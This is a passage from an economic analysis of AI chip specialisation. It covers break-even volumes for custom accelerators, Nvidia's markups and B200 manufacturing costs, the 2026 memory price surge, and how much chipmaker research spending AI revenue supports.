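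If general chips improve by only 8 per cent a year, they double in speed over those 9.2 years. The specialised chip is then worth buying at a much higher price, so its maker can recover the design cost from far fewer sales, and the break-even volume falls to 27,000 chips.

The general condition for breaking even is

advantage = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

Here *g* is the yearly improvement of general chips, and T is how many years the general chips bought for the same money would last. The right-hand side is their average speed over those years, relative to today's.

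The 48 and 8 per cent figures are official American estimates of how fast processors' performance per dollar improved in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013. At low volumes, the equation has the odd implication that a very expensive specialised chip has to stay in use for a very long time. The last two columns below avoid this by assuming that the buyer keeps every chip for four years and can run many general chips side by side, as a data centre does.

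| Speed advantage | Break-even volume, 48% a year (years in use) | Break-even volume, 8% a year (years in use) | Four years in use, 48% a year | Four years in use, 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 (16) | 15,000 (82) | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| 10 times | 167,000 (9) | 27,000 (46) | 83,000 | 37,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 (3) | 81,000 (17) | 920,000 | 250,000 |

Nobody will use a chip for 46 years. If a chip is used for four years, slower progress in general-purpose chips still lowers the break-even volume, but for a chip with a tenfold advantage, that volume falls by about half instead of five sixths.

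The 8 per cent is probably too low as well. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the official price index became unreliable after the early 2000s. The index tracked each chip's price over time, but Intel had largely stopped cutting the prices of older chips when better ones came out, so the index missed much of the improvement. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s. Thompson and Spanuth themselves cite a benchmark on which processors improved by 52 per cent a year until 2005 and by 22 per cent a year afterwards. At 22 per cent, their equation gives a break-even volume of about 74,000 for a tenfold advantage.

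The end of Dennard scaling made specialised chips easier to justify, though by less than the original figures suggest. Most buyers still needed either a large market or a very large speed advantage.

### Games first, neural networks later

GPUs had both, even while general chips were improving fastest. Drawing an image means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Thompson and Spanuth describe an Nvidia GPU that ran at about a third of the speed of an Intel CPU but did 3,584 calculations in parallel, compared with the CPU's 28. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) argues that designers could spread the very high cost of a GPU over all graphics problems.

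GPUs were developed to meet demand for graphics and only later used for neural networks. Researchers had tried machine learning on GPUs by 2005, and Nvidia's CUDA language later made the chips easier to program. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best entry the year before.

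Demand from AI then changed how chips were designed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2017, and about half of those sales came from deep learning. Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits made for neural networks, to its next generation of GPUs, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*. This resembles the feedback Kline and Rosenberg describe, in which a successful product creates the market for the next one.

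### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining chips are about as clear a case of demand-pull as the chip industry offers. Miners earn coins by repeatedly computing a fixed mathematical function, SHA-256. They began with CPUs in 2009, soon moved to GPUs, and from 2013 could buy chips that only computed SHA-256. The US government had published the function in 2001 and chipmakers already knew how to build circuits for it, but nobody would pay for trillions of otherwise useless hashes until the price of Bitcoin rose.

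Thompson and Spanuth's model understates the incentive here because miners compete for a fixed payout. If 100 equal miners share 100 dollars a day, each earns 1 dollar. One who gets a chip ten times as fast earns about 9.20 dollars, mostly at the others' expense. Once nearly all of them have the new chip, each earns about 1 dollar again, and anyone still using a CPU earns almost nothing. A mining chip's main competitor is therefore the next mining chip, however fast CPUs are improving.

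### Google's TPU

In 2013, Google estimated that it would have to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. Outside experts estimated the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a gain equal to seven years of Moore's law, which is about elevenfold if chips double in performance every two years.

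Expected demand explains why Google built the TPU when it did. The chip's main circuit is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, an idea that computer scientists had published in the late 1970s. But Google expected so much demand only because neural networks had started to work well on GPUs, whose development gamers had paid for. Google was also unusual in needing enough chips itself to justify the design, so it did not have to find other buyers.

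Thompson and Spanuth think that deep learning and Bitcoin mining would probably have moved to specialised chips even if CPUs had kept improving rapidly. If so, these two cases, which are the most prominent, are better evidence for the effect of market size than for that of slower CPU improvement.

### Where demand was not enough

Banks and shops depend on databases, so a chip that made databases much faster would have a huge market. Yet an expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialised chip for database transactions was in wide use. Transactions arrive unpredictably, and processing them in parallel is risky. If two people try to withdraw 100 dollars each from an account that holds 125, the computer has to process one withdrawal before the other.

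Climate modelling, by contrast, could in principle use specialised chips to run more precise models, but there are too few climate modellers to pay for the chips. Market size therefore decides which of the technically promising chips get designed, but a large market can do little for a calculation that does not suit specialised hardware.

### What a design costs now

The consultancy IBS estimates that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for about $314 million and checking the design for about $154 million. The estimate is for a company that starts from scratch, as TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains, but most companies reuse earlier designs.

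Earlier estimates of this kind turned out too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* shows that IBS estimated the cost of a 16 nm design at about 310 million dollars in 2014 and at 106 million four years later. A similar correction would reduce IBS's estimate for a 5 nm design from 542 million to about 280 million. Innovium, a start-up that made networking chips, spent about 150 million dollars on its first chip.

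A higher design cost does not necessarily raise the break-even volume, because in Thompson and Spanuth's model that volume is proportional to the design cost divided by the cost of making one chip. Suppose an AI accelerator costs $725 million to design and $5,000 per chip to make. The ratio is then 145,000, compared with 600,000 in their example, so the break-even volume is about a quarter of theirs.

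A company that designs chips for its own use can do a simpler calculation. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) compares the fixed cost with what the company saves on buying and running accelerators:

saving = old cost × (1 − 1 ÷ advantage)

The advantage is the improvement in performance per dollar of total cost. If a new chip delivers 1.3 times as much performance per dollar as the alternative, it saves 23 per cent, and a company recovers a fixed cost of 725 million dollars once it would otherwise have spent 3.1 billion on the alternative. If reusing earlier designs lowers the fixed cost to 300 million, 1.3 billion is enough. The largest AI companies spend far more than that in a year, so even a modest advantage can justify designing their own chip.

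### Custom AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes custom AI chip programmes at Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, most of them with design help from Broadcom or Marvell. Google announced its seventh TPU, Ironwood, in April 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with Broadcom to deploy custom accelerators that would draw 10 gigawatts. Forecasters expected shipments of custom AI chips to grow by about 45 per cent in 2026, compared with 16 per cent for GPUs on general sale.

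This boom cannot be explained by competing chips improving slowly. Heffernan cites an Epoch estimate that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. This is almost exactly the rate for CPUs in their best years. At that rate, a chip that is twice as good as its rivals when its design is fixed loses its lead in about 21 months.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, carries this risk. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Qualcomm, OpenAI, IBM target AI infrastructure efficiency* estimated that it would reach its first data centres by the end of 2026 but would not be widely available until 2028. Another asked whether Nvidia would have caught up by the time the chip was mass-produced. The number of chips these companies need, and the chance to avoid Nvidia's markup, seem to explain their programmes better than any lasting technical lead does.

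Cheaper design would let smaller customers order custom chips too. In *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding*, Shilov (2026) reports on TYLsemi, a start-up that wants to make custom processors affordable for small companies. If it succeeds, more kinds of chip could be designed even without growth in the market.

### Many designs, few processes

Thompson and Spanuth feared that specialisation would slow process technology. As users left general-purpose chips, Intel and its competitors would earn less from each new node and develop nodes more slowly, which would drive away still more users. They expected specialised chips to rely largely on older processes. In 2018, many of their interviewees doubted that shrinking transistors beyond 7 nm would be worthwhile.

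It has not happened so far. Broadcom began shipping a custom 2 nm product in February 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) says that cloud companies planned to adopt 2 nm by 2027, even though a single wafer reportedly cost 30,000 dollars. Foundries have separated the market for processes from the market for designs. TSMC, for example, makes the custom chips of all five AI companies on the same processes that it offers to other customers. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Tesla completed versions of its AI5 chip for both TSMC and Samsung. Although the chip is Tesla's alone, the cost of either process can be spread across many other products.

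Research on a single node also now costs far more than any one chip design. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* estimates that research for a future 7-angstrom (0.7 nm) process will cost 8 to 10 billion dollars, and the cost has been rising by almost 30 per cent per node. One large customer can therefore determine whether a particular accelerator gets made, but developing a node depends on the combined orders of many customers.

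Some evidence does link market size to how often chipmakers introduce new manufacturing processes. Thompson and Spanuth report that the cost of developing and building a leading-edge process rose by 13 per cent a year while chip sales grew by 5 per cent. The number of companies at the leading edge fell from 25 to four in little more than a decade, which let the survivors spread the cost over more chips. In 2016, Intel lengthened the interval between its nodes from two years to three. Thompson and Spanuth read this as a way to spread fixed costs, but smaller transistors had also become harder to make, and we cannot separate the two causes from Intel's timetable alone.

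Specialised chips cannot replace better manufacturing processes for long. Andrews, in *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, summarises a 2019 study by Fuchs and Wentzlaff that measured how much of the gains of specialised chips came from better transistors and how much from better design. The first design for a new task can bring a large gain, but most of the improvement from one generation to the next came from better transistors. Demand thus has a clearer effect on which chips companies design than on the process technology they all need.

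### Packaging, memory and power

AI demand may now be shaping manufacturing processes too. Accelerators need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so their makers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. They place these stacks next to the processor on a shared base, using a packaging process that TSMC calls CoWoS. Broadcom's newest packages hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to 12 memory stacks, while conventional ones hold at most about 2,500 square millimetres of silicon. TrendForce's *The 2026 Semiconductor Inflection Point* calls such packaging a strategic focus of the industry.

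I think the objection is largely right about packaging and memory. Both are manufacturing technologies that account for much of the recent improvement in accelerators, and few phones or laptops need them. But AI demand did not create them. TSMC offered its CoWoS packaging for programmable chips in the early 2010s, and AMD sold a graphics card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2015. AI companies' orders have mainly expanded and improved both technologies, much as they did with the GPU.

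The case that market size drives design is weaker for power delivery. Chipmakers are moving the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. TSMC has presented its version mainly as a benefit for data-centre chips, but Intel first used the technique in laptop processors, so the technique would probably have arrived without demand from AI.

A fall in AI orders would therefore affect some processes much more than others. Phone and laptop makers would still want denser transistors and would keep sharing the cost of new nodes. But they would buy very little HBM or large-scale packaging, so the companies that develop those technologies would lose most of their reason to improve them.

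## Is AI computing getting cheaper because chips cost less to make?

Buyers of AI accelerators pay several times what the chips cost to make, so prices can change a lot without any change in the technology. Price-performance is performance per dollar of manufacturing cost, divided by the markup (the ratio of price to manufacturing cost). If engineers raise performance per dollar of manufacturing cost by 40 per cent and the markup also rises by 40 per cent, buyers see no improvement. If the markup instead falls by 30 per cent, buyers get twice the performance per dollar.

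### Accelerator prices since 2023

Epoch AI estimated the 49 per cent annual improvement in price-performance by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars, and fitting a trend to the results. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49 per cent in November 2026.

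Epoch counts bit-operations by multiplying the number of calculations by the length, in bits, of the numbers used. A chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit calculations a second therefore scores the same as one that does 200 trillion 8-bit calculations. A company that switches its models from 16 to 8 bits may get twice as many calculations from the same chip, but Epoch's figure does not change. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit calculations, which AI training now rarely needs. Both measures can therefore understate what AI companies gained from low-precision arithmetic.

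Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and similar chips. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch estimates what buyers paid for the accelerator alone, without the server. It uses one price for each chip throughout, except for the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If Nvidia cut the price of an existing chip in a slump, these estimates would not include the cut.

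Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so Epoch values those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the GB300's price includes Nvidia's markup. The shift towards in-house chips does not explain the overall trend, because Epoch's figures imply that performance per dollar grew by about 46 per cent a year between the first and last quarters for Nvidia's A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 alone.

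### Rents for the same chip

The price of renting an H100, however, rose in 2026 after falling during 2025. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for reserving one rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. Another provider, Runpod, raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99 over the same period, and Lambda was charging $3.99, up from $2.99 in 2025. The H100 was no worse than before, so these increases of 15 to 33 per cent don't measure technical progress.

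*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted rental prices across 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older GPUs fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but some of its chips came out after October 2024, so much of the increase may reflect better hardware.

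Posted prices can differ from what large customers negotiate. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduces an index based on a survey of buyers and cloud companies.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the manufacturing cost of one Blackwell GPU. The last row of the table is the total minus the other components.

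| Component of a B200 | Estimated cost, dollars |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | 2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | 1,100 |
| Chips and memory lost when packaging fails | 1,000 |
| Two processor chips | 900 |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | 500 |
| Total | 6,400 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI assumed, for example, that 40 to 70 per cent of the processor chips work and that 65 to 95 per cent of packages pass their final test. Losses from failed packages alone could range from $420 to $1,700.

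The processor chips make up only 14 per cent of the B200's production cost, so if TSMC made them for half as much, that cost would fall by about 7 per cent. Better transistors matter to buyers mainly because they let the same area of silicon perform more computation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, then added that prices would vary because Nvidia would sell more than just the chip, Tom's Hardware reported. At $35,000, the price is about 5.5 times the estimated manufacturing cost, which leaves 82 per cent of the price as gross margin. Part of that margin pays for research, software and other costs that Epoch's estimate leaves out. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products is lower, about 73 per cent.

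Nvidia's markup can explain all of the TPU's apparent advantage in performance per dollar. A Blackwell GPU sold at manufacturing cost would deliver roughly five times as much performance per dollar as it does now, more than the TPU v6e delivers at the price Google pays.

A falling markup may also explain some of the improvement since the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated the H100's gross margin at more than 85 per cent, implying a markup of at least 6.7. Price-performance improved about 1.9-fold from the H100 in 2024 to the GB200. If the markup fell from 6.7 to 5.5, that accounts for a 1.2-fold gain and technology for the remaining 1.6-fold. But the two markups come from different analysts, and an error of a few percentage points in either margin could eliminate the difference between them.

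### If Nvidia charged an ordinary markup

If a B200 sold for twice its manufacturing cost, a markup assumed here to be typical of ordinary chips, its price would be $12,800 instead of $35,000. Price-performance would rise 2.7-fold without any technical progress. At an improvement rate of 49 per cent a year, the same gain would take two and a half years.

| Gross margin | Markup | Price of a B200, dollars | Gain in price-performance | Gross profit per chip, dollars |
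|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5.5 | 35,000 | none | 28,600 |
| 73% | 3.7 | 23,700 | 1.5-fold | 17,300 |
| 50% | 2 | 12,800 | 2.7-fold | 6,400 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 8,000 | 4.4-fold | 1,600 |

Lower markups can improve price-performance only until Nvidia sells its chips at manufacturing cost, which would be a 5.5-fold gain. Any further improvement would have to come from chips that are better or cheaper to make.

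Lower prices also leave less money for research. At a markup of 2, Nvidia would earn 78 per cent less gross profit on each chip and would have to sell 4.5 times as many to earn the same total. It might do so if lower prices attracted many new customers. In a slump, however, prices fall because customers want fewer chips, so Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips and earn less on each.

The gain is smaller for a whole data centre, which also needs buildings, cooling, networks and electricity. Let *a* be the accelerators' share of the total cost and *r* the factor by which their price falls. Then

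gain for the data centre = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* × (1 − 1/*r*))

If accelerators make up half of a data centre's cost and their price falls 2.7-fold, the data centre delivers only about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, or 1.2 times as much if they make up 30 per cent. Even if accelerators were free, computing per dollar would only double when they make up half of the cost.

Renters could gain more in a bad slump, because a cloud company has already paid for its chips and buildings. It is better off renting out idle machines for slightly more than the cost of electricity and staff than leaving them off. Rents could then fall too low to cover the cost of building a new data centre, so nobody would have a reason to build one.

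### Did ordinary processors really get cheaper?

Economists had similar trouble interpreting chip prices before the AI boom. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) uses the relationship between price, cost and markup to study Intel and the memory maker Micron. From 1990 to 1995, Micron's cost per transistor fell by nearly 25 per cent a year, but its price fell by only about 13.5 per cent a year because its markup rose.

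Memory makers expanded their factories, and from 1995 to 2001 the price of memory of a given quality fell by almost 54 per cent a year. Costs also fell faster in those years, but the faster fall in prices came mostly from Micron's markup, which had been rising and now fell. After 2001, prices fell more slowly again, even though chipmakers still introduced new process nodes every two years.

Changes in markups mattered less at Intel. Aizcorbe (2005), in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 24 per cent a quarter from 1993 to 1999. Shrinking markups accounted for about 6 percentage points of the fall, and better chips for most of the rest.

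The official American price index for processors was misleading for a different reason. It tracked the prices of individual chips, which Intel had largely stopped cutting. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of a processor that Intel introduced at $182 in 2015 and replaced in 2017 with a faster one at the same price. Buyers got a better chip for the same money, but such an index records no change.

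Statisticians therefore have to estimate how much the improvement is worth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official index, notes that this is easy for a table that changes from maple to oak, but much harder for a processor.

In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on performance, then compares the prices of chips with the same performance in different years. By their preferred measure, the prices of Intel's desktop processors fell by 42 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013. The official index fell by only 6 per cent a year.

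The official figure was clearly too low, but 42 per cent may be too high. Byrne and colleagues also report that processor performance grew by 29 per cent a year from 2004 to 2013 and that the average list price of new processors fell by 11 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these figures suggest that the price of a given level of performance fell by about 31 per cent a year.

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, argues that the finding of continued rapid price declines most likely results from a statistical model that omits important chip features. Adams and Sawyer's data also suggest slower progress. Between early 2009 and late 2019, the average benchmark score of Intel processors priced from $200 to $299 roughly tripled, an improvement of only about 11 per cent a year. But Adams and Sawyer used a different benchmark, and most of their period came after 2013.

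The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses a hedonic method too, but Intel introduces so few chips at a time that the results are noisy. In a regression similar to the official one, Adams and Sawyer estimated that prices fell 2.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Flamm also looked directly at manufacturing costs, using the equation

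cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

If each new node halves the area of a transistor and processing costs stay the same, the cost per transistor falls by about 29 per cent a year when nodes arrive every two years, and by 21 per cent when they arrive every three.

Figures that Intel published in 2015 show processing costs rising by 8 per cent a year in the two years to its 22 nm node of 2012, while the area per transistor fell by 21 per cent a year. The cost per transistor therefore fell by only 14 per cent a year. Intel reported that this decline sped up again at the next node, to 22 per cent a year, so its figures do not show a lasting slowdown.

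Flamm's case for a slowdown is stronger for companies that buy from foundries. Several chip designers complained that transistors had become more expensive at the 20 nm node, and Samsung said the same of its 14 nm process. Nvidia and AMD skipped 20 nm for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016.

If transistors are no longer getting much cheaper, accelerators have to improve through other means, such as better circuit designs and faster memory. But memory became much more expensive in 2026.

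### The memory shortage of 2026

AI companies bought so much memory that its price rose several-fold while the technology kept advancing. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*, the research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by about 4 per cent. That implies the average price rose 4.5-fold, partly because of a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

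The research firm TrendForce reported that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast a further rise of 55 to 60 per cent in the following quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026). Manufacturers were using their most advanced processes and new capacity for servers and HBM, which left less memory for laptops and phones. Prices rose even for products that were selling badly.

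Technical progress continued through the shortage. Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reported that Samsung shipped more HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, in the third quarter. Average DRAM prices were a poor measure of this progress because they rose while the technology improved.

The shortage also shows that cost is hard to separate from markup, because Nvidia's manufacturing cost includes its suppliers' markups. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch assumed about $15 per gigabyte for the older memory in the B200. At the HBM4 prices, 192 gigabytes would cost $4,600 to $8,400 instead of $2,900.

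If nothing else changed, an accelerator with that much HBM4 would cost $8,100 to $11,900 to make. At a selling price of $35,000, Nvidia's markup would fall from 5.5 to between 2.9 and 4.3. Some of the extra cost pays for faster memory, but some is profit that has moved from Nvidia to the memory makers, not a higher cost of manufacturing.

Higher spending on AI does not necessarily buy more computing, because some of it covers higher component prices. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. Meta raised its plan by $10 billion, also citing component prices.

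A forecast in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) shows how large this effect could become. TrendForce expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to rise by 50 per cent in 2027, and the share spent on DRAM and flash storage to rise from 47 to 68 per cent. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

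Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, though more slowly. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). It forecast smaller increases for 2027, of 0 to 5 per cent a quarter by the second half. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected the shortage to get worse, with supply from the leading manufacturers shrinking by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters as they held back shipments.

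If AI orders fell sharply, memory prices would probably fall too, as they did after the mid-1990s expansion, but perhaps not immediately. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* describes long-term contracts that keep prices within an agreed range. These contracts slowed price increases for some buyers in 2026 and could also slow a decline.

### Cheaper at first, slower later

A fall in demand could improve price-performance within months by shrinking markups, as sellers competed for the remaining customers. Over several years, it would slow technical progress, because companies would earn less and cut research. The size of the cut would depend partly on how much of that research AI revenue pays for.

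For example, suppose Nvidia's markup falls from 5.5 to 2 at the start of a slump and technical progress slows from 49 to 25 per cent a year. The table compares this with a case in which the markup and the rate of progress stay the same. All figures are multiples of today's level.

| Years from now | Price-performance with no slump | Price-performance in the slump | Technical progress in the slump |
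|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 54 | 25 | 9.3 |

For almost six years, buyers would get more for their money than they would have without the slump, even though technology would fall behind from the start. If technical progress stopped completely, they would still be better off for two and a half years.

The lower markup might not last. If demand recovered after five years and Nvidia raised its markup back to 5.5, price-performance would drop from 8.3 to 3.1 times today's level, less than half of what it would have been without the slump. Later buyers would then pay the full markup for chips that had improved more slowly, although companies that bought during the slump would still have benefited from the low prices.

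## How much chip research does AI revenue pay for, and what happened to research in past slumps?

Nvidia's sales grew thirteenfold between 2022 and the first half of 2026, almost entirely because of AI. Its research budget grew less than fourfold, and the research budgets of the companies that make its chips grew much less than that. Losing AI revenue would therefore cut research by a smaller proportion than sales. The size of the research cut would depend on whether companies expected the revenue to return.

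### What companies count as AI

Chip companies don't report AI revenue separately, and the nearest figure for Nvidia is its data-centre sales. NVIDIA (2023) reported total revenue of 27.0 billion dollars for fiscal 2023, which is roughly the calendar year 2022. Guru3D's *nvidia releases fourth quarter and fiscal year 2023 financial results* gives data-centre sales of 15.0 billion, or 56 per cent of that total. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres brought in 107.6 of 115.8 billion dollars, or 93 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Some of the 2022 data-centre revenue came from scientific computing and other work that had little to do with AI, so the shift towards AI was probably larger than the rise in data centres' share.

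The category TSMC reports as high-performance computing (HPC) rose from 41 per cent of its revenue in 2022 to 68 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure comes from Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. HPC also includes processors for ordinary laptops and games consoles, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter* (2025).

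AI accounts for most of the recent growth in TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) revenue. The category also includes chips for laptops and consoles, but those products were not selling unusually well. HPC revenue rose from 18.9 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025, or 57 per cent of TSMC's 33.1 billion total, to 31.8 billion of 46.7 billion a year later. TSMC's other sales rose only from 14.2 to 15.0 billion, so HPC accounted for about 95 per cent of the company's growth.

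Adding these companies' AI revenues would count the same money several times. Nvidia pays TSMC out of its sales, and TSMC uses part of that payment to buy machines from ASML and from Applied Materials, an American company that makes equipment for depositing and shaping layers of material on wafers. The two equipment makers split their sales figures into memory and other chips, and neither category corresponds to AI. Research budgets are easier to add because each company reports its own research spending.

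### Research added since 2022

NVIDIA (2026) reported spending 18.5 billion dollars on research in the year to January 2026 and 13.4 billion in the following six months, a rate of about 27 billion a year. TSMC reported operating expenses of 7.8 per cent of revenue in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Research made up roughly three quarters of those expenses in late 2025. If it still does, TSMC spends about 9.2 billion dollars a year on research.

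The last column of the table shows how much each budget would have grown if the old trend had continued. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew by 7 per cent a year. With wages rising by 4 per cent a year, a budget has to grow by about 11 per cent a year to match that growth.

| Company | Latest period | Sales, 2022 and latest | Research, 2022 and latest | Growth in research | Growth on the old trend |
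|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, billion dollars | First half of fiscal 2027, yearly rate | 27 and 356 | 7.3 and 27 | 3.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| TSMC, billion dollars | 2026, research estimated | 76 and 176 | 5.5 and 9.2 | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| ASML, billion euros | 2025 | 21 and 33 | 3.3 and 4.7 | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Applied Materials, billion dollars | Fiscal 2025 | 26 and 28 | 2.8 and 3.6 | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
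| SK Hynix, trillion won | 2024 | 45 and 66 | 4.9 and 5.0 | none | 1.2-fold |

TSMC's sales for 2026 include its forecast for the fourth quarter. The figures for SK Hynix predate the 2026 memory shortage, so its research budget has probably grown since.

Only Nvidia's research spending has clearly outgrown its trend from before the AI boom. TSMC's is slightly above its trend, and the equipment makers' budgets are close to theirs. Nvidia accounts for about three quarters of the research money the five companies have added since 2022, and it spends that money on circuits, networks and software. The companies that work on transistor scaling have added much less.

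There are at least three ways to measure how much research AI revenue pays for. If every dollar of revenue pays an equal share of the research budget, high-performance computing (HPC) pays for about two thirds of TSMC's research, or $6 billion a year. If AI pays only for the increase in TSMC's research spending since 2022, the figure is at most $3.7 billion. If that spending would have followed its earlier trend without AI, AI has added less than $1 billion. By the same three measures, AI pays for about $25 billion, $19 billion and $16 billion of research a year at Nvidia.

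The last measure may understate AI's contribution to research. Demand for phones and laptops was weak for much of this period, and without AI orders TSMC might have let its research fall below the old trend. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company was planning prudently for 2027 because expensive components and economic uncertainty were still hurting consumer products (Exame, *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026).

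AI revenue also pays for research that doesn't appear in a research budget. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia paid 13 billion dollars in connection with Groq, an inference-chip start-up whose technology it licensed. That was 70 per cent of what Nvidia spent on its own research that year. The payment mostly rewarded work that Groq's investors had already funded, but the prospect of such payments encourages investors to back other chip start-ups. If AI revenue fell, they would have less reason to do so.

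Capital spending (on buildings and equipment) has grown too. Nvidia's rose from 1.8 billion dollars in fiscal 2023 to an annual rate of about 9 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. TSMC's rose from 36 billion in 2022 to a planned 60 to 64 billion in 2026, about seven times its research budget. TSMC intends to spend 70 to 80 per cent of this on its advanced processes and 10 to 20 per cent on packaging, testing, masks and other items. ASML's capital spending rose from 1.3 billion euros in 2022 to 2.1 billion in 2024, and Applied Materials' from 0.8 billion dollars to 2.3 billion in fiscal 2025. But SK Hynix's fell from about 19 trillion won in 2022 to about 16 trillion in 2024.

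### If spending went back to its 2022 level

At recent exchange rates, the five companies in the table spent about 23 billion dollars on research in 2022 and now spend about 48 billion. If they all returned to their 2022 budgets, the total would fall by 53 per cent. The total for the four companies other than Nvidia would fall by only 28 per cent, from about 22 billion to 16 billion.

If the companies instead returned to the number of researchers they could afford in 2022, when wages were lower, the total would fall by about 46 per cent including Nvidia and 18 per cent excluding it.

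The fall of 18 to 28 per cent is the more relevant range for transistor scaling, and it lies between the flat and halved research effort considered earlier. Nvidia's budget is the better guide for AI accelerator design, and it would fall by more than 70 per cent if it returned to its 2022 level. These figures leave out Samsung, Intel, Micron and many smaller companies. Several of these depend less on AI, so including them all would probably reduce the percentages.

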